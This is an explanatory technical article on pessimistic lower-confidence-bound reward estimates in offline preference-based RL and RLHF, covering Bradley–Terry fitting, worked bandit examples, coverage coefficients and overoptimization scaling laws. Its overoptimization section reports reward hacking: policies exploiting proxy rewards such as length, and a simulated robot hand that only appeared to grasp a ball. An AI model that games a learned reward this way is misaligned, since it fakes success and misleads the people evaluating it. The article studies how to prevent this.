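# Lower-Confidence-Bound Reward Estimates in Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning and RLHF

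## Why lower a learned reward where the data are thin?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. The rule it learns, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, is called its policy. The reward is easy to write down for a game, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns from their comparisons to score outputs, and training uses that score as the reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the policy is the model itself. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of today's post-training, alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement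 learning on tasks with checkable results.

The learned score is an estimate whose accuracy depends on how many similar responses raters compared. Where they compared few, it can be much too high or too low, and training then favours the responses whose scores are too high. One remedy is to replace each estimate with a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is chosen so that the true value lies above the bound with high probability. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound is called pessimism.

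The need to lower a learned reward where data are thin is clearest in offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset and collects no new data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples, since an algorithm that learned by experiment would try out its early, bad decisions on real patients and students. The same need arises in RLHF whenever the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

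### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) illustrate the standard procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They began with a language model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They showed hired raters pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better, and later released 64,832 such comparisons. Next they trained a reward model, a copy of the language model with an added output that returns a single number for a post and a summary. Finally, they used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

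What links a comparison to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b as

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

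The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward, and researchers have to set it by choosing a baseline. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats this arrangement as an offline contextual bandit. A bandit problem is a choice among options with unknown average payouts. In the contextual version, the policy receives a prompt and picks one response to it. This is the simplest setting in which the trouble with learned rewards appears.

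### How hard the policy pushes on the score

With a reward model in hand, the usual training objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

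*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective's exact solution as π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The policy therefore depends exponentially on errors in the reward. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.3 too high becomes about twenty times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be.

Best-of-n is a simpler method that doesn't train the policy. It samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Raising n optimizes the score more strongly and moves the output distribution further from the reference policy. For years researchers took this divergence to be exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds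 log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly right when each response is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Even when the reward estimate for every option is unbiased, the highest estimate can be too high on average. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit in which every option has a true reward of zero. Each sample average is zero plus noise, with variance 1/N for an option sampled N times. The greedy policy treats these averages as exact and picks the option with the largest one, which is above zero on average. That option is likely to have few samples, because averages over fewer samples are noisier. The choice and the error come from the same data, so they are correlated, and averaging over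 options does not cancel the error.

Suppose a policy must choose among three options with rewards between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the data are direct samples of reward rather than comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N samples of an option's reward is within √(log(2/δ) / (2N)) of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Option | Samples | Estimated mean | 95% margin | Lower bound |
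|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 500 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| C | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The greedy policy chooses C because four lucky samples gave it the highest estimated value, although its true value of 0.50 is the lowest of the three. The LCB rule chooses A. It rejects C because the data cannot rule out that C is poor, even though they don't show that it is bad and more samples might have shown it to be excellent.

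Pessimism corrects for differences in how well each option's reward is known, so the margins matter here only because they differ. If each option had been sampled 500 times, subtracting the same 0.06 from all three estimates would not have changed their order, and the greedy and pessimistic choices would have agreed.

Choosing the option with the highest lower bound also guarantees a limit on the loss, provided every true mean lies within its margin of the estimate. The chosen option's value is then at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true value. The loss is therefore at most twice the best option's margin, however badly the data cover the other options. For all three margins to hold at once with 95% confidence, they must widen slightly, to 0.05, 0.07 and 0.77. The rule still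 chooses A, and if A is the best option, the loss is at most about 0.10.

### Where pessimism came from

Algorithms that learn by experiment usually do the opposite and add a bonus to options they have seldom tried. If an estimate is too high, the algorithm tries the option, sees a poor reward and lowers the estimate. An offline algorithm can't make that correction because it can't try the option. By 2020, several research groups had built offline algorithms that either lowered their estimates for poorly covered actions or kept the policy near the behaviour in the data. These worked well in experiments, but theory mostly assumed datasets that covered everything. Jin and colleagues subtracted the exploration bonus as a penalty. For tasks with many steps, they proved a version of the bound above, in which the loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take.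 They also showed that no method can do substantially better when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that the greedy rule can do badly even with good data. In their illustration, the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the many other options gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these other options appears in the data once and happens to give 1, the greedy rule chooses it. They proved that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem on which the greedy rule has an average loss of nearly 0.3, even though the best option is expected to supply more than 90% of the data. On the same problem, the LCB rule's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is now the size of the whole dataset.

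Copying the most frequent choice does far better than LCB when the best option is known to make up more than half of the data. Its loss then falls exponentially in N. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the margin makes LCB optimal both in this case and when the best option is rare. Zhu and colleagues later extended the argument for pessimism to human comparisons. They found that in some cases the greedy policy has an average loss of at least 0.1 at any sample size, while a pessimistic policy approaches the optimum. Their method needs a set of reward functions compatible with the comparisons, because there are no direct reward samples to average.

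### Overoptimization in language models

Bandit proofs do not establish whether any of this happens with neural reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the problem measurable in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

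The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first and then fell, and the stretch past the peak is what the field calls overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

where α and γ are fitted separately for each method. In the first curve the gold score peaks at d = α/2γ, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

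Larger proxies had smaller γ, so the gold score began to decline later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise of the same size everywhere, with both normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true reward. With equal variances, the expected true reward would rise by half a point for each point gained on the proxy. Noise of this kind would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in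 the training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. As in option C, the score is high where the data are thin, but a neural network offers no sample count from which to compute a margin. Substitutes, such as the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, are approximations.

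Later experiments confirmed the basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget. By that formula, further optimisation gains nothing once K passes log M, and going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 22%.

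A rise and fall is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm however large n is. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

### Errors that more data would not remove

The labels in the gold-model experiment were right by definition, but human labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work, because the gap between the labels and what people actually want is a second source of overoptimization. They mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The summarisation project had met the same problem in an earlier study, where raters approved of summaries that the researchers thought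 fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained and monitored their raters closely. Those raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The Bradley–Terry model accounts for random disagreement of this sort, which averages out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that raters share remains. Suppose raters consistently give option C 0.20 more than it deserves, perhaps because it sounds confident, and C now has 10,000 samples instead of 4. Its estimate settles near 0.70 with a margin of about 0.01, so its lower bound is 0.69, well above its true value of 0.50. That is also above A's lower bound of 0.66, so the pessimistic rule now picks C as well.

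## How is a lower bound computed from comparisons?

This example again has three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, but the data are comparisons instead of direct samples of reward. Raters preferred A to B in 240 of 400 comparisons, and C to B in 3 of 4. Nobody compared A with C.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. A's estimated advantage over B is therefore log(240/160) = 0.405, and C's is log(3/1) = 1.099. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in such an estimate, is √(1/wins + 1/losses). If the errors are roughly normal, a one-sided 95% lower bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate.

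| Response | Estimated advantage over B | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.099 | 1.15 | −0.80 |

The greedy policy picks C and the pessimistic policy picks A. The normal approximation is crude for four comparisons, but an exact binomial calculation gives C an even lower bound, about −1.11.

This kind of tally doesn't work with real preference data, because raters seldom see the same pair of responses twice. The estimates for some responses therefore have to draw on comparisons between others. Zhu and colleagues make this possible by assuming that the reward is a linear function of known features.

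### The pessimistic maximum-likelihood method

Each pair of prompt x and response y has a feature vector φ(x, y) of d numbers. For a language model, these can be the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. The reward is θ* · φ(x, y), where θ* is an unknown weight vector. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed and assume that every feature vector has norm at most L and that θ* has norm at most B, so all rewards lie between −LB and LB.

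The method has five steps.

1. **Fit the weights.** For comparison i, let z_i be the features of the winner minus the features of the loser. The usual fit, which minimises the average of −log σ(θ · z_i), is then ordinary logistic regression and gives the estimate θ̂.

2. **Record what the raters compared.** The matrix Σ = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ is the covariance of the feature differences, where n is the number of comparisons. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀΣu is the average squared difference along u between the two responses in a comparison. It is large if raters often saw pairs that differed in that direction, whichever response they preferred.

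3. **Draw the confidence set.** Write ‖u‖_M for √(uᵀMu). With probability at least 1 − δ,

   ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f = C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

Here λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible, C is a constant not specified in the theorem, and γ is the smallest slope that σ can have over the possible differences in reward. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrower in directions that more comparisons tested.

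4. **Compute the lower bound for a policy.** Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of policy π over prompts, and v the feature vector of the baseline. The bound is the lowest advantage over the baseline that any weights in the ellipsoid would give:

   Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − f · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹).

   The first term is the estimate and the second is the margin.

5. **Choose the policy** with the highest Ĵ(π).

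The inequality in step 3 follows from the shape of the fitting objective. At the true weights θ*, the objective's slope is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so it is about √(d/n). The objective also curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in the directions the data tested. The slope must therefore reach zero, at the objective's minimum, within about √(d/n)/γ of θ*.

Step 4 has a closed form because the minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid has one. The formula does not use the assumption that θ* has norm at most B. Including that assumption could only raise the minimum, so the formula still gives a valid lower bound.

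The margin applies to the policy as a whole, not to each response separately. Errors on different prompts can partly cancel, so the margin on the average reward is never larger than the average of the separate margins. However, the best policy can no longer be found by choosing the response to each prompt separately.

The worked example fits this scheme with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0), C = (0, 1) and v = B. A 95% ellipsoid has to contain both weights at once, which raises the multiplier on the standard errors from 1.645 to about 2.45. The lower bounds fall to 0.16 for A and −1.73 for C, but A is still the pessimistic choice.

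### Why the loss is at most twice the margin

The limit on the loss derived earlier for three options also holds for policies. Let J(π) be the true advantage of a policy over the baseline, π* the optimal policy and π̂ the pessimistic choice. The loss splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second part is at most zero because π̂ has the highest lower bound. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the third part is also at most zero, and the first is at most twice the optimal policy's margin, so

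loss ≤ 2f · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹).

In the example, with the ellipsoid's wider margins, the loss is at most about 0.50 if A is the best response, but the limit rises to 5.65 if C is the best, which guarantees very little. The norm in this formula is a concentrability coefficient, and the next section explains what it requires of the data.

### What the baseline does

The choice of baseline can affect the lower bounds, even though adding the same amount to every reward changes no comparison. The table gives the lower bounds from the worked example for each possible baseline, with the original multiplier of 1.645.

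| Response | Baseline A | Baseline B | Baseline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | −2.60 |
| B | −0.57 | 0 | −3.00 |
| C | −1.21 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Pessimistic choice | A | A | C |

With C as the baseline, pessimism picks C, which has only four comparisons. The estimates are unchanged, with A 0.405 above B and C 0.693 above A. But only those four comparisons connect C to A and B, so C's position relative to them is uncertain. That uncertainty lowers C's bound when B is the baseline, but it lowers the bounds of A and B when C is the baseline, because C has no uncertainty relative to itself.

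A lower bound on a learned reward is therefore always a bound on the advantage over some baseline. The baseline's own bound is zero, and the rule selects another policy only if that policy has a higher reward than the baseline under every set of weights in the ellipsoid. The baseline should therefore be an acceptable fallback.

A rule that minimises the worst-case loss against the best response needs no baseline, but it is not cautious here. With the same 95% margins, the loss from choosing A could be as large as 2.60, because C may be much better, while the loss from choosing C is at most 1.21. The rule therefore picks C, as the greedy policy does. The uncertainty about A and C counts equally against both, so the choice between them depends on their estimated rewards.

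Zhu and colleagues give a different reason for including v. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them provides no information about the first weight. With v = 0, the method bounds the absolute reward of each response, which depends on that weight, so the margin grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the features of the second response, the first weight cancels and the margin stays finite.

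They also remark that subtracting v does not change the resulting policy. This is true of the greedy policy, because v shifts every estimate equally. But subtracting v can change the pessimistic policy, as the table shows, because v also enters the margin, where it affects policies unequally. Their rule of thumb is to use the feature vector that appears most often in the data. In the worked example that is B, which took part in all 404 comparisons, and the result is sensible. The rule doesn't always work, as their own example of the greedy policy failing shows.

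### A case where more data does not help the greedy policy

The example has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), but the third has no effect because the third feature is always zero.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a1 and a2, and one is between a2 and a3. However large n is, the estimate of the first weight depends on that single comparison. The rater should prefer a3, but under the Bradley–Terry model a2 wins about 27% of the time. When a2 wins, the estimated first weight is positive, so a1 and a2 appear better than a3 and a4. The greedy policy then picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1.0.

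The average loss of at least 0.1 mentioned earlier comes from this case. The proof assumes more than 500 comparisons at one step, and its bound is loose, since the greedy policy's expected loss is about 0.27 in large samples.

With v = 0, the pessimistic policy has a3 as its baseline, with a value of zero. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the lower bounds of a1 and a2 are no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1.0, so the policy chooses between a3 and a4 and loses at most 0.1. The difference between a4 and a3 is (0, 1, 0), the same as the difference between a1 and a2, so n − 1 comparisons provide information about it. By the normal approximation, the lower bound of a4 is typically above zero after about 1,100 comparisons, and the rule then usually picks the best response. The theorem limits the loss to a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

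No rater ever saw a4. For the ordinary bandit, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the success of the LCB rule partly by how often the best option appears in the data. With linear features, the rule's success depends instead on whether the comparisons tested the direction in which the best response differs from the baseline.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated this example, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank, but the greedy policy kept failing. The estimated weights still converged in the norm of step 3, because that norm gives the first weight an importance of only 1/n. A reward model can therefore keep improving on data like its training data without becoming safe to maximise.

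The rule of thumb for the baseline fails here. It selects a2, the most frequent response in the data, which takes part in every comparison. The advantages of a3 and a4 over a2 then both depend on the single comparison between a2 and a3, and one comparison cannot establish with 95% confidence that a3 is better. The pessimistic rule stays with a2, or moves to a1 once the data show that a1 is slightly better. Either way it loses at least 1.0, which is more than the greedy policy loses on average. The margin at a4 relative to a2 never shrinks, so the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful.

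### No method can do much better in the worst case

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with more than six features and enough comparisons, for every method there is a problem on which its loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Here Λ is the largest allowed value of the norm in their guarantee, computed with v = 0. Their guarantee depends on Λ, d and n in the same way.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, raters mostly compare the second response with the third, and compare the first with the third in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases. The first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently for each prompt. If the gap is about Λ√(d/n), there is too little data to tell which of the two is better, and any method will choose the wrong one for a substantial fraction of the prompts.

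The match is only up to constants, including γ. All the rewards in this construction are small, so γ is close to 1/4, its most favourable value. The proof therefore does not show that the guarantee has to weaken as quickly as it does when γ shrinks.

### Rankings of several responses

Raters often rank K responses instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by assuming that the rater picks each response as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights can be fitted to whole rankings, or each ranking can be split into K(K − 1)/2 pairs that are treated as ordinary comparisons. OpenAI split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF.

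Zhu and colleagues show that fitting whole rankings and fitting the separate pairs within them both give estimates that converge, and that both lead to good policies when combined with pessimism. In large samples, fitting whole rankings is more accurate because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. It was also more accurate in their simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, and the advantage was larger with nine. Their finite-sample bounds favor separate pairs instead, because the margin for whole rankings has an extra factor of K², where K is the number of responses in each ranking, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

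### How large the margins are

A comparison gives the most information about a difference in reward when both responses are equally likely to win. If p is the probability that one response wins, the information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and close to zero when one response is almost certain to win. The standard errors in the worked example are therefore 1/√(N · p(1 − p)), where N is the number of comparisons and p is 0.6 or 0.75.

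Zhu and colleagues instead compute their ellipsoid as if every comparison were the most lopsided one possible. They state γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)). The factor 1/γ, which multiplies the margin, is about 150 at LB = 5, compared with 4 if all rewards were equal. This makes the margin about 38 times as wide, and offsetting that would take about 1,400 times as many comparisons. Their proof, however, uses 2LB in place of LB, since two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by that much, and this raises the factor to about 22,000.

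Margins this wide make the method useless, though not unsafe. If A's margin in the worked example were 38 times as wide, its lower bound against B would be about −5.9, and the rule would return B even though A won 60% of 400 comparisons.

Later work removed part of the excess. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) studied algorithms that choose which comparisons to request. They derived a confidence ellipsoid whose radius grows with √κ instead of κ, where κ = 1/γ. At κ = 150, this shrinks the radius by a factor of about 12. For the offline problem, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weights each comparison by its estimated p(1 − p), much as the worked example does. Lopsided comparisons then widen the margin only in the directions they tested. Even if all the comparisons are lopsided, the bound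 improves on that of Zhu and colleagues by a factor of √κ.

Li and colleagues also measured κ while training a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. It was about 172, give or take 85, which corresponds to a largest reward difference of about 5.1. Their offline experiment used 4,096 features and 30,000 comparisons, a realistic scale at which √(d/n) is 0.37. Multiplying this by κ gives 63, far more than the largest reward difference, while multiplying it by √κ gives 4.8, which is close to that difference. Neither figure includes the constant C or the norm that measures coverage. The offline experiment tested the reward model's accuracy, not a pessimistic policy.

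Some of the dependence on κ is unavoidable. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) constructs bandit problems with yes-or-no outcomes in which any reliable algorithm needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to κ, which corresponds to a margin that grows with √κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that a better-shaped confidence set can remove √κ from the radius, but that the factor returns in the bound on the loss. If raters nearly always agree, their choices show which response is better but give little information about how much better it is.

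Neural reward models add another difficulty. When Zhu and colleagues extended their error bound to nonlinear rewards, the bound gained terms that depend on the reward function's curvature and do not shrink as n grows. They left open how to remove these terms. They also said their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network and suggested substitutes, such as penalising departures from the starting model.

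### Faster learning when one response is clearly best

The 1/√n rate describes the worst case, in which the reward gap between the best response and the next is so small that it is hard to detect from the data. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) instead assumes that each prompt has a unique best response and that the gap stays fixed as data accumulate. A wrong choice then requires an estimation error larger than the gap, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with n.

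Their method estimates the difference in reward between any two responses by combining the log-odds from the pairs that raters did compare, with weights that keep the variance low. It then picks the response that these estimates rank above all the others. For large enough n, the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(cH)), where c is a constant and H measures how hard the problem is. Each inferior response has a ratio, the variance factor of its estimated difference from the best response divided by the square of the reward gap between the two, and H is the largest of these ratios. Chen and Tan proved a lower limit of the same form, so in general no method can improve how the loss depends on H.

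If the estimates in the worked example were exactly right, C would be the best response, with a gap of 0.693 over A, and H would be about 212. With 404 comparisons, n/H would be only 1.9, so the exponential decline would hardly have begun.

This method is greedy, meaning it subtracts no margin. Its loss still vanishes as the dataset grows, unlike in the example with four responses, because Chen and Tan hold the share of each kind of comparison fixed. Doubling the dataset therefore doubles the number of comparisons for every pair in it. In the example of Zhu and colleagues, the crucial pair has only one comparison, however large the dataset becomes.

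Chen and Tan explain that they did not adapt the pessimistic method because its guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for a δ chosen in advance, and an exponentially small expected loss would require a δ that depends on H, which is not known beforehand. Their own method requires more of the data, because the compared pairs must determine the difference in reward between every two responses to the same prompt, including the bad ones. Otherwise, Chen and Tan show, two different reward functions can fit the comparisons equally well, and no method has a vanishing loss under both.

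## What must the comparisons cover for the guarantee to hold?

The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most twice the margin of the best policy. That margin depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent what the best policy does. A concentrability coefficient measures coverage, and a smaller coefficient means better coverage.

### One policy or every policy

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the coefficient as the largest value, across actions, of the probability that a policy takes the action divided by that action's share of the data. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples of option A, 500 of B and 4 of C, the coefficient is 1.5 for always picking A, 3 for B and 376 for C.

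Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for one policy, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage requires it for every policy that training might return. If A is the best option, the example has good single-policy coverage but poor all-policy coverage.

The greedy policy needs all-policy coverage because its loss has two sources of error: the estimate can be too low for the best policy and too high for the policy that the greedy rule picks. Nobody knows in advance which policy the rule will pick, so the data would have to cover them all. The derivation of the limit on the loss showed that pessimism removes the second error even if few data cover the chosen policy, so only the best policy's margin remains. For a language model, this greatly reduces the comparisons needed, since all-policy coverage would require them for every kind of bad response that training might produce.

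A single unlucky label can mislead a method without this protection. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) constructed problems with three responses in which the best response makes up more than half of the data. There is about a 10% chance that a poor response appears once and the rater prefers it. Several popular methods then learn a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

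Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the reverse case, in which the best response has few comparisons and a rater happens to reject it. Pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because it only guarantees a result close to the best policy that the data cover. Training can therefore worsen a starting model that already favoured the best response.

### FREEHAND: pessimism for any class of reward functions

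The linear method of Zhu and colleagues needs fixed features. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction and also covers tasks with many steps. At each of H steps, the policy takes an action based on the current state, which leads to a new state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, τ. A rater compares two whole trajectories, and the probability of each choice depends on the difference between their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The reward r(τ) can be any function of the trajectory and need not be a sum over steps.

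The FREEHAND algorithm starts from a class of candidate reward functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent. V(π, r) denotes the average reward policy π would earn if r were the true reward function.

1. **Fit a reward function.** Choose the function r̂ in the class that makes the recorded choices most probable.

2. **Keep every function that fits nearly as well.** The confidence set R contains each function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the log-likelihood of r̂.

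3. **Plan for the worst function in the set.** Choose

   π̂ = argmax over π of the minimum over r in R of [V(π, r) − V(b, r)],

   where b is a baseline distribution of trajectories.

As in the linear method, the baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

The earlier comparisons, in which A beat B in 240 of 400 and C beat B in 3 of 4, illustrate the second step. Suppose the class allows any rewards for the three responses and the slack is about 3.0, which corresponds to the 95% ellipsoid in large samples. The lowest advantage over B within the set is then 0.16 for A and −1.47 for C, compared with 0.16 and −1.73 from the ellipsoid. The two methods agree for A, which has plenty of data, but differ for C because the likelihood from four comparisons is far from symmetric and the ellipsoid does not account for this.

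### The coefficient and the theorem

FREEHAND's coefficient measures how wrong a candidate reward function can be about a policy while still being nearly right about the recorded pairs. For a candidate r and the true reward r*, let

Δ(τ, τ′) = [r*(τ) − r*(τ′)] − [r(τ) − r(τ′)].

This is the candidate's error about the difference between two trajectories. The coefficient of a target policy π is

C(π) = the largest value, over r in the class, of E[Δ(τ, τ′)] / √(E_data[Δ(τ, τ′)²]),

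or zero if that value is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from π and τ′ from the baseline. In the denominator, both come from the data.

With B as the baseline and the average taken over the recorded pairs, the coefficient is about 1.0 for A and √101, or about 10, for C, because C appears in only one comparison in 101.

Unlike a ratio of probabilities, this coefficient can be small for a response that is absent from the data. In the earlier example with four responses, no rater saw a4, so its ratio is infinite. But with a3 as the baseline, its coefficient is close to 1, because the comparisons between a1 and a2 tested the same difference. The assumption of linear rewards makes this possible. If the class contained every possible reward function, comparisons between a1 and a2 would provide no information about a4.

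Zhan and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ c · C(π) · κ · √(log(𝒩/δ) / n).

n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, and κ is the factor from the previous section that grows when choices can be lopsided. 𝒩 measures the size of the class by the number of brackets (pairs of upper and lower limits) needed to enclose all its preference probabilities to within 1/n. For linear rewards with d features, log 𝒩 is roughly proportional to d, and the theorem matches the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If the coefficient is ten times as large, the same bound requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

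The proof first shows that the true reward function is in the confidence set with high probability, and that every function in the set predicts the raters' choices accurately on pairs like those in the data. Small errors in predicted choices imply small errors in reward differences, up to the factor κ. The coefficient then converts the error on the data into an error on the target policy. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear method.

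The algorithm never uses the target policy, so the bound holds for every target. The learned policy can therefore be compared with a policy that is slightly worse than the best but much better covered, if one exists. If the target is the baseline itself, the numerator is zero, and so is the coefficient. This means the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline, however few comparisons there are. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of trajectories in the data as the baseline. Estimating its average reward from a sample adds a small error that shrinks as 1/√n.

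This guarantee is weak if the data are poor. In the example with four responses, nearly all the comparisons are between the two worst, and a policy that only matches their average reward loses about 1.05. The guarantee also assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true one, which nobody can verify when the reward model is a neural network and the comparisons come from human raters.

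### Why whole trajectories are harder to learn from

When an algorithm observes the reward at every step, the data only need to cover each step of the target policy separately. A comparison of trajectories gives information only about their total rewards, so coverage is measured by the ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data.

The two ratios can differ enormously. Suppose the policy that generated the data picks the target's action half the time at each step, independently of its other choices. The per-step coefficient is 2, but over 20 steps only about one trajectory in a million (2²⁰) matches all of the target's choices. In general, a per-step coefficient of C can correspond to a per-trajectory coefficient of C^H. In the construction that Zhan and colleagues use in their proof, the target's trajectory never appears in the data, so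 the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite.

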